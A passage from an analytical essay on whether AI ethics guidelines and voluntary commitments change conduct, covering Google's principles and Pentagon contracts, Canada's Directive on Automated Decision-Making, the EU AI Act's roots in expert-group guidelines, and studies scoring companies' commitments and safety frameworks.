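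The letters, sent in June, gave examples of apparent breaches. One principle requires that people can find out the basis of an automated decision, but Facebook told users only that they saw a post because of "many factors". Another requires an unambiguous rationale for every decision, but Google explained why a user saw an advertisement by referring to "general factors" and to information that the publisher had collected.

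After many emails, phone calls and meetings, only Twitter gave a proper answer, saying it agreed with the principles. It had also taken a step towards accountability by letting users switch to a chronological feed, but that was in December 2018, before the first edition came out. Google sent a vague comment. Facebook promised an answer but never sent one.

Konstantinos Karachalios, IEEE's managing director, told Kayser-Bril that asking why Google and Facebook showed no sign of implementing the principles was the "wrong question". He said the principles were not a technical standard like WiFi, which companies can adopt quickly. IEEE wanted to educate the profession and shape policy, and he considered the document a great success in policy. He said the OECD had based its AI principles closely on IEEE's, and that Germany's data ethics commission had benefited from IEEE's expertise. Kayser-Bril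 replied that the social effects of automated systems depend on the concrete steps technology companies take.

Unanswered letters are weak evidence about conduct, and Kayser-Bril doesn't claim that any of the companies had promised to follow the principles. IEEE's members are individual engineers, few of whom could redesign Facebook's news feed on their own. The opaque explanations are better evidence, because they show that two widely used products fell short of the principles in mid-2019.

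Karachalios was judging his own organisation's work, and the OECD's principles are not legally binding either. Lundgren, who is outside IEEE, offers some support. He reports that a discussion draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* became the starting point for several technical standards, which can underpin regulation. If Karachalios is right about its purpose, a guideline can succeed without any company adopting it, and AlgorithmWatch's labels don't capture that kind of success.

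### Conduct and legislation

The two sides disagree on whether guidelines change what companies do, and on whether they delay legislation or prepare the way for it. De Laat looked for evidence on both questions. He identified 24 companies that built their own AI and had either published principles or joined the Partnership on AI, then searched the web for signs that they had acted on their commitments. About three of the largest had taken valuable steps, mainly by developing and releasing software tools for others to use. He concludes that those companies are not merely ethics washing.

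De Laat deliberately chose companies with the expertise to change how AI works, so the share among all companies with AI principles may well be lower than the three out of 24 he found. On the other hand, he searched only in English and relied on what companies had made public, so he would have missed internal changes.

It is also unclear how much the principles contributed to the tools. Hagendorff observes that guidelines most often mention principles such as accountability, privacy and fairness, for which engineers have found or can look for technical fixes. He sees much less progress on goals such as diversity among AI developers or protecting whistleblowers. Companies may be acting on the parts of a guideline that suit their engineers, who might have built the tools anyway.

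The effect probably also varies by company. The essay in AlgorithmWatch's inventory cites a 2019 study of firms developing internet-connected devices, by Ustek-Spilda and colleagues. Some saw ethical principles as an obstacle to innovation, some treated ethics as part of compliance, and some idealists thought it gave their products a market advantage. Sanctions would presumably matter most for the first group, which is least likely to follow a voluntary guideline.

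De Laat found that about ten of the 24 companies publicly accepted an urgent need for government regulation alongside self-regulation. This counts against the simplest version of the ethics-washing charge, that companies publish principles to avoid regulation altogether. But most of these companies wanted regulation to focus on high-risk uses, and a company can endorse regulation in general while lobbying against a particular bill. Hagendorff considered Google's 2019 call for AI laws vague and superficial.

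Guidelines may well both delay legislation and help prepare it. IEEE's principles could have helped the OECD write its own, while a company could have used its own principles to argue that no statute was needed. To show that a particular guideline delayed legislation, a researcher would need to find a bill that politicians dropped or weakened because of it. The best evidence that a guideline helped prepare legislation would be a law or an official standard that adopted its requirements.

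## What became of guidelines on the list

AlgorithmWatch's labels describe the situation in spring 2020, but the later history of some entries is well documented. AlgorithmWatch labelled Google's advisory council a binding agreement and the company's AI principles a voluntary commitment. It labelled Canada's directive a binding agreement and the guidelines of the EU's expert group a recommendation. These cases can't provide a success rate for the other documents because they are not a random sample. All three issuers are powerful and closely watched, and far more is known about them than about, say, the Finnish bank whose guidelines are also on the list.

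### Google's council and its principles

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 and ended it nine days later, on 4 April. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) wrote on Google's behalf that eight outsiders, including an economist, a philosopher and a former diplomat, would meet four times that year to consider difficult questions arising under the company's AI principles, such as facial recognition. The announcement gave the public no way to bring the council a complaint, so it probably didn't meet AlgorithmWatch's definition of "binding" even while it existed.

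Google employees helped end the council by objecting to one member, Kay Coles James of the Heritage Foundation, over remarks they considered transphobic. Their letter had around 2,500 signatures by the time Google dissolved the council, according to Gizmodo. In his note on the closure, Walker wrote only that the council couldn't work as Google wanted "in the current environment".

Google's AI principles also followed staff protests in 2018 against Project Maven, which used the company's AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) reports that the episode made Google wary of defence work in general. Google published the principles in June 2018, with a list of applications it would not pursue. Data Center Dynamics quotes the list, which ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, as well as surveillance "violating internationally acceptable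 norms".

Google removed both pledges on 4 February 2025. In their place, it now promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" in line with users' goals, social responsibility, and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Google's post on the new principles, *Responsible AI*, did not mention the old promises, according to an AFP report in Fortune (2025). In the post, the company says it consistently reviews and updates its policies. The new text is harder to hold Google to, because an outsider could compare a weapons contract with the old list but can't easily see whether oversight inside the company is "appropriate".

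Anyone could object to the change but had no right to an answer. A letter from Senator Markey's office criticised the new language as vague. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a 2026 assessment of AI governance, notes that leading AI laboratories revise their voluntary commitments unilaterally and rates those commitments as "failing" on four of six dimensions.

Employees tried again in April 2026, when Google was negotiating to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models in classified operations. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that more than 600 of them, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, asked the chief executive to refuse. Google signed at about the same time. According to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026), the contract allows "any lawful government purpose". It bars autonomous weapons and domestic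 mass surveillance without human oversight, but gives Google no veto over the government's lawful operational decisions. On 1 May the US Department of War named Google among eight companies with similar agreements, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

Some researchers left. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) covers Sofia Liguori's resignation in October. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes a failed campaign inside the company against the deal and recalls that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, insisted the AI principles "haven't changed".

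The old pledge might not have prevented the deal. Gemini is a general-purpose model, so Google could have argued that injuring people was not its main purpose. Google was also returning to defence work while the pledge still stood; Markey's letter cites a Wired headline from November 2021, "3 Years After the Project Maven Uproar, Google Cozies to the Pentagon". Google still showed some restraint after the pledge ended. It left a $100 million contest to build drone swarm technology in February 2026, after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Staff pressure and commercial interest seem to explain more of Google's conduct than the wording of its principles does.

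### Canada's directive

Canada's directive has much more force. It took effect on 1 April 2019 and gave departments a year to comply, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). It applies to software that makes or supports administrative decisions, meaning those that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, but exempts systems still in testing. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains how departments should decide whether the directive covers a system.

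Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before it puts a system into use. The assessment is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The score places the system at one of four levels, and the requirements become stricter at the higher ones. In the version of April 2023, the main differences were these:

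| Level | Expected impact | Expert review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | None | Software may decide | None |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible | At least one expert | Software may decide | None |
| III | High, hard to reverse | At least one expert | A human | Head of the department |
| IV | Very high, irreversible | At least two experts | A human | Treasury Board |

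Departments must also test their data and models for unintended bias, monitor the outcomes, and tell people how they can challenge a decision. A department that buys proprietary software must make sure the government can inspect and test it, and can let outside parties audit it. The directive's requirements are specific enough for officials to act on, which is rarely true of the guidelines that Haas and Gießler called vague.

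The directive is less precise about consequences and sets no fixed penalty. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government spending, may take any measure under the Financial Administration Act that it considers appropriate. A separate framework sets out the consequences for institutions and individual officials. People who receive a bad decision can use only the appeals they already had.

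There is little public evidence on how well departments comply. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that nearly half of the published assessments concern the immigration department. That department may automate more decisions than others do, or other departments may be failing to publish their assessments. Officials told the forum that assessments improve when lawyers and subject specialists work on them alongside IT staff.

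In November 2025 the Canadian government released its first register of federal AI systems. It lists more than 400 systems from 42 institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). Many are early experiments or don't make decisions about people, so they may not all need assessments. But researchers could compare the register with the published assessments to look for gaps.

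The directive also requires a review every two years. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* discussed challenges including peer review, explanations and the timing of published assessments, though it did not represent the views of the government as a whole. The fourth review was due to produce a revised text in late spring 2025, according to the Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. These reviews improve the rules but do not replace an audit of whether departments follow them.

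Canada still offers some evidence that a binding document changes conduct. The published assessments exist because the directive requires them. Determining whether they led to fairer decisions would require comparing decisions made with and without these safeguards.

### From the EU guidelines to the AI Act

AlgorithmWatch lists the EU expert group's text as "Draft Guidelines for Trustworthy AI", although the final version came out in April 2019. "Recommendation" was the right label, since the group could not bind anyone. Yet much of the text became law. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it wrote in its explanatory memorandum that the requirements for high-risk systems derived from the group's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. The final Act, adopted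 in 2024, lists the group's seven requirements in recital 27, part of its non-binding preamble. Its binding articles treat them unevenly:

| Requirement in the guidelines | What the AI Act does with it |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to oversee high-risk systems |
| Technical robustness and safety | High-risk systems must be suitably accurate, robust and secure |
| Privacy and data governance | Sets standards for the data behind high-risk systems; privacy remains mainly a matter for data protection law |
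| Transparency | Requires instructions for high-risk systems and disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Requires checks for bias in data, but sets no general duty of fairness |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Leaves most of it to voluntary codes of conduct |
| Accountability | Requires records and conformity checks, and provides for fines |

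The group also softened its guidelines during drafting. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, had helped prepare a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and AI that people can no longer understand or control. In April 2019 he wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that industry representatives had insisted on removing the phrase. The published guidelines call such matters "critical concerns". Köver and Fanta's *No red lines* takes its title from this dispute.

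In June 2019 the same group recommended a ban on mass-scale scoring of individuals, one of the red lines deleted from its guidelines. The AI Act prohibits certain forms of social scoring by both public authorities and companies. It doesn't cover autonomous weapons, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. The Act has no general ban on AI that people can't understand or control, but it does require human oversight of high-risk systems.

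The Act's duties take effect in stages. The prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and the first duties for makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Transparency obligations followed in August 2026. The duties for high-risk systems draw the most on the expert group's work. The Act originally set August 2026 for most of these systems, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties, to December 2027 at the latest for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

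*Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models and datasets, about a month after the AI Act's transparency obligations began. Of the 1,394 documentation pages that mentioned the Act, 1,128 (81%) contained short statements about compliance or responsibility. These mostly state who is responsible, not how anyone complies, which was also Thiel's complaint about corporate pledges in 2019. The comparison is limited because a publisher can comply without naming the Act, and many models on the platform may fall outside the Act's main duties.

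There is more direct evidence that the guidelines prepared the law than that they postponed it, since the Commission named them as the source of its requirements. Critics can argue that they postponed it based on the order of events. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose civil law rules on robotics, in a report that is also on AlgorithmWatch's list. The Commission set up an expert group the next year and did not propose an AI law until 2021. But this order doesn't show that the Commission would have moved faster without the group, or that a law written in 2018 would have been as broad.

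This success would be hard to repeat with other recommendations. The Commission had appointed the group and could act on its text by proposing legislation. An NGO's list of demands or a company's principles would usually start much further from becoming law.

### Testing whether commitments change conduct

An experiment can show, at least on a small scale, what would have happened without a guideline, which case histories can't. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill ran the experiment that Hagendorff later relied on, reported in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States and asked each to imagine starting work as a lead developer at a fictional company. About half, chosen at random, learned that the company's culture rested on the ACM's *Code of Ethics*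 and saw a short version of it. The others learned only that the culture rested on strong ethical standards.

Everyone then chose between two courses of action, or "unsure", in 11 situations. The researchers took most of these from dilemmas that programmers had posted online and adapted others from an earlier study of business students. In one, participants had to decide whether to download company data to a personal hard drive to finish work at home. The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers in any situation.

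Because the students were randomly assigned, the experiment is good evidence about cause, but on a narrow question. Both groups had heard that their employer cared about ethics, so it tested only what the code adds to that message. Some situations also left little room for improvement. In the hard drive case, 32 of the 34 students without the code already chose to stay late at the office.

The groups were also small, with about 50 people in each, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. A gap would have to reach roughly 20 percentage points to count as significant, and more after the researchers corrected for asking 11 questions. On a question about collecting user data, 59% of the professionals with the code chose the second option, against 46% of those without it. The participants also only reported what they would do, with no deadline or manager pushing them to do otherwise.

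McNamara and colleagues also found that students who brought up Volkswagen's emissions scandal were less willing to write software that cheats a test, and none of those 19 students would do it. The researchers didn't assign who knew about the scandal, so other differences between the students may explain this, but it suggests that a concrete example may work better than a code of ethics. Several earlier experiments in other fields found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code of ethics, while others found no effect.

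The most detailed evidence on companies concerns promises newer than AlgorithmWatch's list. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing their models for dangers and protecting them from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

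The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Wang and colleagues give that average as 17% in one place and 23% in another because Palantir has zero in their text and full marks in their table. The highest average, 92% for marking AI-generated audio and images, is inflated because companies that make no such models received full marks. The eight that do make them averaged 84%.

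These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that protects its models well but doesn't disclose it gets a zero. But Wang and colleagues gave credit for steps toward a commitment even when the company also did something that worked against it. Meta, for instance, earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

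The study can't show that the commitments caused any of this behaviour, because it has no comparison group of companies that made no promises and no measurement from before 2023. For example, all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the next eight, but the first group included the largest AI developers, which had more staff and more to publish. A score of 53% is therefore possible whether the commitments changed a good deal or nothing.

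At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage severe risks. By November 2025 eight of them had not done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria, most of them adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

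Like AlgorithmWatch in 2020, Stelling and colleagues assessed the texts rather than what companies did, and they found similar weaknesses. Companies often promised to act "as appropriate", few described an independent check on their decisions, and some had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation.

The legal position of these documents has changed, however. Developers of the most advanced models can demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires such a framework. California's law SB-53 requires large developers to publish one and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of the company's own framework. This resembles Lundgren's proposal to make companies liable for breaking guidelines they declare they follow. But such liability also gives companies a reason to promise less, and Stelling and colleagues note that what would count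 as a violation remains unclear.
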